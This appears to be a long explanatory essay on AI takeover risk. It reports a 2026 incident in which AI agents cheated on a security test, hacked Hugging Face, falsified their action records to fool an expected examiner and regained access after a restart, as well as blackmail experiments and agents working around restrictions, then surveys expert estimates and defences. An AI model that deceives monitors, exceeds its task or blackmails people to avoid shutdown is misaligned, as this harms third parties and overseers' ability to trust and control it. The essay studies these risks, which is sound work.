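| 26 June to 4 July | Gained administrator control of the software store and overloaded it | After an alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
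| 5 to 7 July | Lost their old message board | Replaced the store, fixed some flaws and restarted the tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Didn't notice the attack |
| 19 to 20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert and connected the agents with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 to 29 July | Some copies kept running | Announced the incident and shut the models down, finding the last active version on 29 July |

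### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed signs of other agents in the software store, and it posted a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July.

Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. One agent suggested that they could calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and another, whose task was solvable, confirmed that its calculated flag matched the real one. But the agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that an AI examiner would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such examiner, so the agents could have received full marks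 by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the examiner they expected.

Hundreds of agents took part in this work. One with a large budget of computing time handed out hundreds of assignments. Others set up mailboxes and made rules about who could use shared tools. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing important messages. The rules didn't always help. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead.

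The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort because some agents thought the company might hold records revealing how the test was scored. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day it found a way to make the company's servers disclose private files. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. Within 13 hours of running their first commands on a Hugging Face machine, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's computers. They also downloaded four private collections of code. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

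Wijk and colleagues analysed why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scoring was the main motive for about 60. OpenAI's report instead describes agents looking for solutions, which would make this a very large case of ordinary cheating. Studying the scoring program in order to deceive it is more worrying, because a system attempting a covert takeover would have to study and deceive its overseers in the same way.

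### Falsified records and abandoned runs

To convince the examiner, the agents had to change the record of what they had done. They developed a method that made the record show one command while the computer ran another, and they improved it over several days. At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contain such false entries. The ones the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but printed "SPOOFTEST". Agents also tried to delete evidence from earlier in their records, apparently without success.

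Some experiments required an agent to risk its own chance of passing. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see how the scoring worked. Some agents therefore left behind a script that would report to the message board once scoring began. This helped only the other agents, and a mistake could make the agent that left the script fail. In other experiments, agents tried to crash the program they were supposed to break into so that an easier version might replace it. Several agents ended their own runs in experiments like these.

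This was less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because many of the volunteers believed that seeing the calculated flag had already disqualified them. Other agents used that belief to pressure them. One told a reluctant volunteer that it had nothing to lose and that its experiment would save hundreds. Another volunteer still had a large budget but reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Minutes before submitting, the agent that had first proposed the reporting scripts removed its own, more ambitious script because it put the risk of spoiling its answer at more than 10%. Agents with little time left took many of the greatest risks, as the act-or-wait model would predict, though they were risking a test score rather than trying to gain power.

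Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part. Another asked on the board whether it could use stolen e-mail credentials to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset. A third agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had asked complied, though both agents were willing to break into a company's servers. No agent warned a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering it.

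### What the investigators could not check

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they would study and agreed the questions with them in advance. They depended on OpenAI for data, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They estimate that they saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They did not study the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or how the behaviour arose in training.

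The researchers couldn't read that much text in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, even though agents running on the same model had joined the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. It once described a deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

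The investigators' difficulty in detecting deception weakens their finding that the agents "only rarely" seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands, and Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says that the team discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate their records on its second-to-last day. The investigators also wrote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

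### Hiding and attacking at the same time

In Bostrom's account of a takeover, an AI hides first and attacks later. The Hugging Face agents hid and attacked at the same time, and they attacked a company partly to learn how to hide their cheating. They worked hard to fool the examiner they imagined and often tried to get past automated security checks, but their known attempts to mislead people were modest. In one of the clearest cases, an agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary network diagnostics. The agents also wrote their plans in reasoning that a real examiner might have been able to read.

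An AI doesn't need to be a skilled deceiver to escape notice if the people overseeing it overlook the evidence they have. Much of what these agents did went unnoticed even though they weren't trying to hide it. Staff saw message-board activity in May and again in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't understand its significance in early July.

The incident fits neither a covert takeover nor an open conflict, because the agents wanted a test score rather than control over people. But it does support the argument that power is useful for almost any goal. In pursuit of a passing mark, agents collected passwords, computers and administrator rights, and 66 of the 100 in the study of motives wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. The agent that had organised much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection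 to the test, which suggests that it valued access only as a means. (Its run ended soon afterwards, so this is weak evidence.)

### Halfway to a takeover, or a badly run test?

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt like it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing kinds of behaviour, not giving a probability. In a typical case from early 2026, a single agent altered a test or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated on projects that continued after individual agents' runs had ended. She thinks another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.

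From there, as in Christiano's scenario, the agents could gain control of the company and eventually seize power by force. Cotra adds that they could recruit newer models, and that governments and armed forces might by then depend on the company's systems. In late August, she thought the leading agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden group within six months. But she conceded that the agents in July "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky".

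Events on 19 July lend her some support. Agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator control. Cotra told Patel that, judging by OpenAI's timeline, they also finished one of the earlier agents' projects. However, the second half of the journey may be much harder than the first. The July agents showed no sign of an aim beyond the test, and the incident can't show how soon training might produce one.

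*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) rejects this description of the incident. It argues that people at OpenAI set the goals and the safeguards, and that talk of rogue agents helps the company present ordinary negligence as an unforeseeable accident. By its count, 64 days passed between the first warning that OpenAI's staff noticed and the shutdown of the last active version of the model. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating.

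Their case against the company is strong, but they are less convincing when they say there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. The agents did not resist when OpenAI finally shut them down, but its milder fixes in early July had failed, and agents found another way to communicate within a day of the restart. A company can also be to blame for an accident because it trained agents to pursue the wrong aim and then guarded them badly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written in July, also allows that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and may have botched the test environment, but it argues that people miss the point when they play down the episode as something other than a misaligned AI going rogue.

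OpenAI accepts that its agents were misaligned but calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers cut the rate at which models compromised outside systems by more than 99%. This is reassuring about everyday products, but less so about takeover scenarios that begin inside an AI company, where developers run their newest models with safeguards off. OpenAI's review also found that, during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. In a later update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the attack the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified, so it knows of milder cases.

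### Other unwanted actions

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR found that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively when their tasks were hard. This suggests that the agents in July behaved as earlier agents had, but on a much larger scale. Since then, other companies and outside researchers have disclosed at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

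Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. On 9 October 2026, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

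None of these agents seems to have been trying to gain power over people or preserve itself. A finding about the Chinese model GLM-5.3 is closer to the concern about covert takeover. In October 2026, Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The paper reports that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its behaviour in training would affect later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, not plotting against them. But Apollo warns that a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way. A hidden aim could then survive retraining, which a patient covert takeover would require.

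### Blackmail in the laboratory

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, reports the best-known experiments on AI systems turning against their users. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to the e-mail of an invented company. In one scenario, the e-mails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

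These experiments showed that models from competing companies could choose to harm a person without anyone asking them to. The figures don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, because the researchers put the secret in front of the model, threatened its goals or its existence, and left it few other ways to respond. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Blackmail is also hard to classify as a tactic of covert or open takeover, since it uses a threat but works only if the victim keeps quiet.

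In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was being tested. The model's own conclusion determined which group each run fell into, so the comparison doesn't establish that belief caused the difference. If belief did cause it, a test that a model recognises could greatly understate the danger.

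### Which failures leave a record?

People can count only the incidents they notice, so conspicuous failures are overrepresented in the record. Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems, and the agents' traffic had already crashed OpenAI's software store. But if an agent slightly slanted a report to its developers, they might not notice.

AI agents' misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months even on a website that anyone can visit. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents turned such a website into a bulletin board for one another. Stanciuc's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026) reports that they left more than 15,000 edits there in May and June, and that nobody detected the edits until late August.

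Suppose a company's agents commit 100 acts of sabotage and 100 careful deceptions in a year. If the company detects 90% of the sabotage and 5% of the deceptions, it will record 90 acts of sabotage and 5 deceptions. Sabotage will look 18 times as common, although the two were equally frequent. The company could correct for this if it knew its detection rates, but it can't learn its detection rate for deception from the deceptions it caught. It could estimate that rate by planting deceptions and counting how many its reviewers found, although a capable AI might hide things better than the people who designed the exercise.

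Staged tests let researchers study agents without waiting for an incident, but they can exaggerate the danger as well as understate it. An experimenter who arranges a shutdown, a secret and an e-mail account may provoke behaviour that would rarely occur in an office. ExploitGym accidentally did something similar by giving persistent agents tasks that nobody could complete. But customers also ask for impossible things, and a company that tells an agent to meet an unreachable sales target might provoke similar behaviour outside a laboratory.

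Hidden failures must be undercounted to some degree, but that is not evidence that they are common. The July records give some reason to doubt that those agents were secretly plotting against people. The agents discussed their cheating so openly in their reasoning that they would probably have mentioned any plan to deceive their developers. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been so open because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. If developers began rewarding reasoning that looked innocent, later agents might learn not to mention cheating or deception there.

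## Which kind of failure do experts think more likely?

Experts disagree about which kind of failure is more likely, and few surveys have covered the question. In one survey from 2020, AI safety researchers as a group gave almost equal probability to each of the scenarios listed. None of the main surveys includes a direct choice between covert takeover and open conflict, so readers have to infer experts' views from questions that divide the possibilities differently.

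### The survey that asked about scenarios

The closest attempt is by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at organisations that work on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. Each respondent supposed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then said how likely each of these was to have been the cause:

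- a single hostile AI that quickly became able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*
- AI systems that had learned to seek influence and failed catastrophically once they were strong enough, as in Part II of Christiano's 2019 essay
- AI systems that pursued easily measured goals until people permanently lost some of their influence, as in Part I
- a war between humans that AI had made worse
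- deliberate misuse of AI
- some other scenario

The three takeover scenarios received 16%, 16% and 18% on average, together about half the total. The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. "Other" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the alternatives respondents described had never been published.

The averages were even, but many respondents held strong opinions. Nearly two-thirds gave at least three of the options no more than 10% each, and every option received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Yet respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be of the odds of a fair die).

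Of these scenarios, Part I is closest to gradual disempowerment, but respondents were to count a catastrophe there only if neither of the first two scenarios also happened. A society that slowly handed over its power and then suffered a violent breakdown would therefore count as a breakdown. The first two scenarios could each include both a long hidden phase and an open fight, so the survey can't distinguish covert from open takeover. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledge problems separating the scenarios and describe their results only as "signposts".

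The answers also leave out how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and one who puts it at 50% could both assign 16% to the hostile superintelligence. The first would then give that scenario an overall probability of 0.8%, and the second 8%.

### What AI researchers in general expect

A much larger survey from late 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. In one set of questions, respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The figure for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful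 tools, such as engineered viruses, was 73%.

That ranking mostly concerns what people do with AI, so it is limited evidence that AI systems themselves would take covert routes. The survey also can't separate how likely respondents thought each outcome was from how bad they thought it would be. They may have been more concerned about manipulation because they thought it more likely, even if they thought a virus would be worse.

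In a question more closely related to takeover, respondents judged whether at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median rating fell below an even chance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 arguably already had that trait.

The researchers also asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", using three wordings for different groups of respondents.

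| Cause and time span in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The first question covered disaster from AI advances in general, and the second covered only disaster from losing control of AI, so consistent answers to the second would be no higher than answers to the first. The median answer to the second was twice as high. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. The same effect could bias comparisons between a vividly described open war and a vague decline.

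Newer work has not settled the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and people with good forecasting records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven who answered exactly zero, the estimates ranged from just under one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts. The published results discussed in *Introducing LEAP* concern the speed of progress. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030, but corrected this after readers pointed out that panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later say such progress had happened.

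In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Comments from some of them showed that they had different outcomes in mind. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not call a future disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no people of today's kind left.

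### Critch and the slow route

Andrew Critch, who devised the flash economy scenario, is one of the few researchers to give separate probabilities for a fast and a slow route. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gives a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any mental work people can) and dies out as a result. He thinks most of this danger falls before 2030, meaning that extinction would be unavoidable by then and everyone would be dead before 2040.

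He adds another 50% for "industrial dehumanization", in which companies automate one industry after another until machines can run an economy without people. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, another version of the essay, he describes this as a gradual process that involves many systems and has the effective consent of at least a small fraction of humans. The last people would die between 2040 and 2050 from pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict, so even this gradual process may end in fighting.

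Critch counts any extinction that follows a loss of control in the 35%, even if industry causes it, so the two figures don't overlap. Humanity gets past the first danger in the other 65% of futures, but he expects it to die out anyway in about 77% of those (50 divided by 65). One reader objected that if people had solved the control problem, someone's deliberate or accidental use of the technology would probably kill everyone long before industry did. Critch agreed that extinction within a decade would most likely come from loss of control, but his second figure runs to 2050.

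A different reader shared his suspicion that the slow route is at least as dangerous, though with lower estimates. This reader thought that overseeing near-term AI might be technically easy, and that frightened people would prevent a sudden jump in ability. Another answered that the heads of the major AI companies are excited about such a jump and are pursuing it. Much of the disagreement about routes depends on whether people expect this jump to happen. People who expect it worry about losing control within a few years, while people who expect society to prevent it have more reason to worry about what happens after that.

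### Christiano, then and now

In 2023 Christiano guessed that the chance of an AI takeover was 22%, with 15 points coming from systems that humans build and 7 from smarter systems that those AIs build later. He thought most people would die in about half of the takeovers. He added a 9% chance that most people would die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance that humanity would ruin its future in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. Takeover made up slightly less than half of the 46% total.

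He asked readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

His 2026 estimates cover shorter periods than his 2023 estimate, which was mainly for the decade after somebody builds powerful AI, whenever that might be. The rough 10% he gave Patel in November covers a single year, and Constantin reports that a week earlier, at the Hinton Lectures, he had called takeover a high risk within three years.

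He may therefore have changed his mind more about timing than about danger. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, dividing that 10% by his one-in-three chance of superintelligence gives a 30% chance of takeover once it exists. That is not far above the 2023 figure of 22%. The calculation is rough, because only the 10% allows for some slowing down.

### Two views from Anthropic

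Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade (quoted in Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). A colleague had just resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, but he worried that later systems would improve themselves and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He did not say whether extinction would follow years of deception or a sudden attack.

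Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research could expect very similar outcomes, although Shlegeris's figure looks more alarming. In 2026 Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, but he mostly accepts his colleague Greenblatt's view that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. Multiplying these figures gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

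Anthropic's chief executive declined to give a probability. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He rejected the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling, and acknowledged that some or all of the dangers he described might never appear. But he thought the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023. When he warned in September about AI agents taking over the internet, he again gave no probability of a takeover.

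| Who and when | What the estimate covers | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover, whether or not people die | Mostly within 10 years of powerful AI | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most people die because of a takeover | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future in any way | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |
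| Critch, 2024 | Extinction after losing control of an early system | To 2050 | 35% |
| Critch, 2024 | Extinction through industrial dehumanization alone | To 2050 | A further 50% |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Several dangers from powerful AI | None given | No number |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | 10 years | About 35% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
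| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |

### One belief, several answers

In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, someone who keeps a database of such estimates warned that most aren't directly comparable because people define the outcome differently and attach different caveats. One person's answer can also change with the definition. A participant in the forum discussion *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* gives a single-digit probability to AI suddenly taking over and quickly killing everyone, but a higher one to extinction or disempowerment from any cause.

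Comparing covert takeover with open conflict is harder still, because one takeover can involve both. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher believes there is a 10% chance of a takeover that stays hidden throughout, a 10% chance of one that starts hidden and ends in open force, and a 5% chance of one that is open from the start. The total risk is 25%. The researcher would answer 20% if asked about takeovers with any hidden stage, but 15% if asked about takeovers with any open force.

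| How the survey sorts takeovers | Covert | Open |
|---|---|---|
| By how they begin | 20% | 5% |
| By how they end | 10% | 15% |
| Any that include the stage at all | 20% | 15% |

With the same beliefs, the researcher appears to find covert takeover four times as likely as open conflict in the first row but less likely in the second. The answers in the third row add up to 35% because the survey counts the mixed case twice. Bostrom's scenario, the "race" ending of *AI 2027* and the takeover Christiano now describes are all mixed cases. A useful survey would ask about each stage separately and ask how likely the first is to lead to the second.

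The choice of respondents also affects the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. It adds that people who think the subject is silly may not respond. Safety researchers usually chose their jobs because they were already worried. A critic of the 2026 summit poll complained that the organisers had partly invited people who shared their ideas, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

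Grace's survey reached far beyond that circle, but it has drawn a different complaint. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. It also reports critics' view that speculation about the future distracts from present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. That objection is about priorities and doesn't show that the respondents' estimates are too high.

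### Why some experts give both routes a low probability

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. Their beliefs fell into two clusters: that AI is a controllable tool, and that it will become an uncontrollable agent.

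| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% |
| Human-level AI for science is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

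(The second statement used the term AGI, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.)

If AI systems remain tools, neither a covert takeover nor an open revolt can happen, because no system would be aiming at power. Gradual disempowerment could still happen, since companies can replace people with tools. The off switch works better against open conflict than against deception, because people don't switch off a system they trust. It can also be slow to work, as it was for OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, even though the agents didn't resist. Of these objections, the belief that such AI is too distant to worry about now looks weakest, given AI's mathematical results in 2026.

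In Field's survey, the experts least worried about catastrophe also knew least about AI safety research, and 63% of respondents had either never heard of the argument that power is useful for almost any goal or had only heard of it. Ignorance may explain some of the scepticism, but people who find the arguments silly also have little reason to study them. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, so the respondents may not be representative.

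A better-informed sceptic, reviewing a 2021 report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, expected people to correct misbehaving systems much more easily than the report supposed, partly because a dangerous system would not emerge in isolation. Disaster would then require one of two rather specific conditions: many systems deceiving people in the same way for a long time, or a sudden leap in ability. This objection applies to both kinds of failure, because a covert takeover needs the lasting deception and an open attack on a prepared society probably needs the leap. The cooperation among the Hugging Face agents weakens the objection somewhat, but it lasted only days and the agents did little to hide it from people.

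Sceptics can also reach a low figure by multiplying probabilities. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI systems develop lasting aims of their own, a one-in-five chance that such systems get past every check, and a one-in-five chance that they can then defeat or outmanoeuvre everyone who opposes them. The overall chance is 0.8%. But these steps, like the obstacles on Steckler's list, aren't independent. Raising the last two chances to one in two gives 5%, the median answer to two of the three extinction questions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Fairly sceptical assumptions can therefore lead to a risk that few people would accept from any other technology.

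The technology journalist Carl Franzen is more hopeful. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence, and that people could fight a hostile system with the help of equally powerful AI. He is more afraid of people who use AI to hurt other people. His first claim assumes that intelligence brings concern for humans, which people worried about misalignment deny. An AI that valued humanity's existence might also keep people alive without letting them decide anything. His second claim is stronger, but it depends on the AI systems helping people actually being on their side, and a covert takeover would begin by deceiving people about that.

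## Which kind of failure deserves more attention?

How much attention a failure deserves depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be, whether people could recover from it, how early they would notice it, how many people already work on it, and whether more work would help. The most likely failure therefore doesn't always deserve the most attention.

The benefit of extra effort is roughly p × L × r, where p is the chance of the failure, L is how bad it would be, and r is the share of the risk that the effort would remove. Suppose failure A has a 10% chance of happening and failure B a 4% chance, and both would be equally bad. A thousand people work on A and 20 on B, and each doubling of the workforce removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Twenty more people would cut the risk of B by 0.4 percentage points but the risk of A by only about 0.03 points. They would therefore do more good working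 on B, even though A is more likely.

But a field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. If doubling the workforce on B removed only 0.5% of its risk, the 20 people would do slightly more good on A.

| | Covert takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Open conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad? | Permanent loss of control, with few or many deaths | Permanent loss of influence, in comfort or in poverty | Could kill most people |
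| Can people recover? | Only before the AI is too strong to remove | Probably at first, then less and less | Only if they win |
| What warning would they get? | Few signs they would recognise | Many signs that are easy to misread | Failed early attempts, or none |
| Who works on it? | Many AI safety researchers | Few people | Mostly experts on disease, weapons and computer security |
| Does more work help? | Probably, but success is hard to confirm | Unclear, because nobody has a concrete plan | Yes against weaker systems, less against very strong ones |

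The first row depends on values as well as facts. Someone who judges failures by deaths will put open conflict first, but someone who accepts Bostrom's wider definition of an existential catastrophe will think a permanent loss of control that kills no one may be almost as bad.

### The case for each priority

The case for giving covert takeover more attention is that it often precedes open conflict. In most of the detailed takeover stories, an AI first secretly gains the money, robots or positions of trust that later make force effective. Stopping it at that stage would also prevent the war. People also can't wait for a clear warning before they act. One Google DeepMind researcher, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says of AI: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

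The same secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the work is succeeding. If a dangerous system and a safe one behave identically until the end, researchers could spend years perfecting methods that catch only clumsy deception. This is a serious problem, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

Gradual disempowerment may deserve priority because few people study it and solving alignment would do little to prevent it. It could happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that businesses will want to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. They expect more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Automation may also leave parts of existing jobs to people. Truck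 drivers, for example, inspect their vehicles, secure the freight and deal with customers, and these tasks are much harder to automate than motorway driving.

That argument holds as long as human checking is worth its cost. If AI became so reliable that the delays reviewers caused outweighed the errors they prevented, the same profit motive would lead companies to remove the reviewers. The lack of a plan is more of a reason to hesitate before moving thousands of people into this field than to avoid funding a few dozen, who could at least find out which kinds of influence people are losing.

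Open conflict could kill most people within weeks, and the survivors might get no second chance. Preparation also matters because an AI that expects its developer to replace it might attack early, when its odds are poor and good defences could still defeat it. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, doubts that such an attack would get far. He points out that biological weapons are very hard to make, that nuclear launches require several people to act, and that most large financial institutions keep offline backups. These obstacles are real, but most exist because people worried about such attacks and paid for protection.

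If a patient AI attacked only when it was sure to win, defences designed for the final battle would come too late, and the money spent on them would have done more good earlier, while the AI was still acting covertly. This is a reason for people who can work in or with AI companies to make preventing covert takeover their first priority. The argument is weaker for people with other skills. A vaccine researcher can't easily retrain in alignment, and an economist may contribute more by studying gradual disempowerment, which few people work on.

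### Which defences work against several failures?

Some defences are useful whichever failure is most likely. One is protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model.

| Defence | Covert takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Open conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Outside evaluation of AI companies | Strong | Some | Strong |
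| Secure model weights | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Slower development | Strong | Some | Strong |
| Rules on AI influence and political use | Strong | Some | Weak |
| Protection against engineered disease | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Weak | Some | Strong |

The first four defences act before an AI has chosen a strategy. A well-aligned system wouldn't try to seize power by either route. Secure weights make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company, and for a rival to steal a model that its developer has judged too dangerous to use. Outside evaluators can report problems that a company would prefer to ignore. Slower development gives everyone working on these defences more time.

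None of the four does much to stop firms and governments from replacing people with AI that works well. Alignment research might even speed this up, since people hand more decisions to systems they trust.

The last three defences have narrower targets. A law requiring political campaigns to disclose their use of chatbots would protect only against manipulation, and a stockpile of vaccines would protect only against a virus. Limits on autonomous weapons mainly protect against open conflict, but they also keep governments dependent on soldiers who can refuse orders. That dependence is one of the sources of influence that people stand to lose gradually.

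A narrow defence can still be worth building if it also protects against human attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders should concentrate on the places where attacks happen, because a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive e-mail could be used for marketing or fraud, and the model may have no way to distinguish them, but a filter can still catch the fraud. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of the necessary materials. This check works whether the customer is a terrorist or someone an AI has hired, though an AI with its own laboratory and supplies could avoid it.

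### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Slower development helps against the most routes, but no company wants to slow down alone. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about this problem. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

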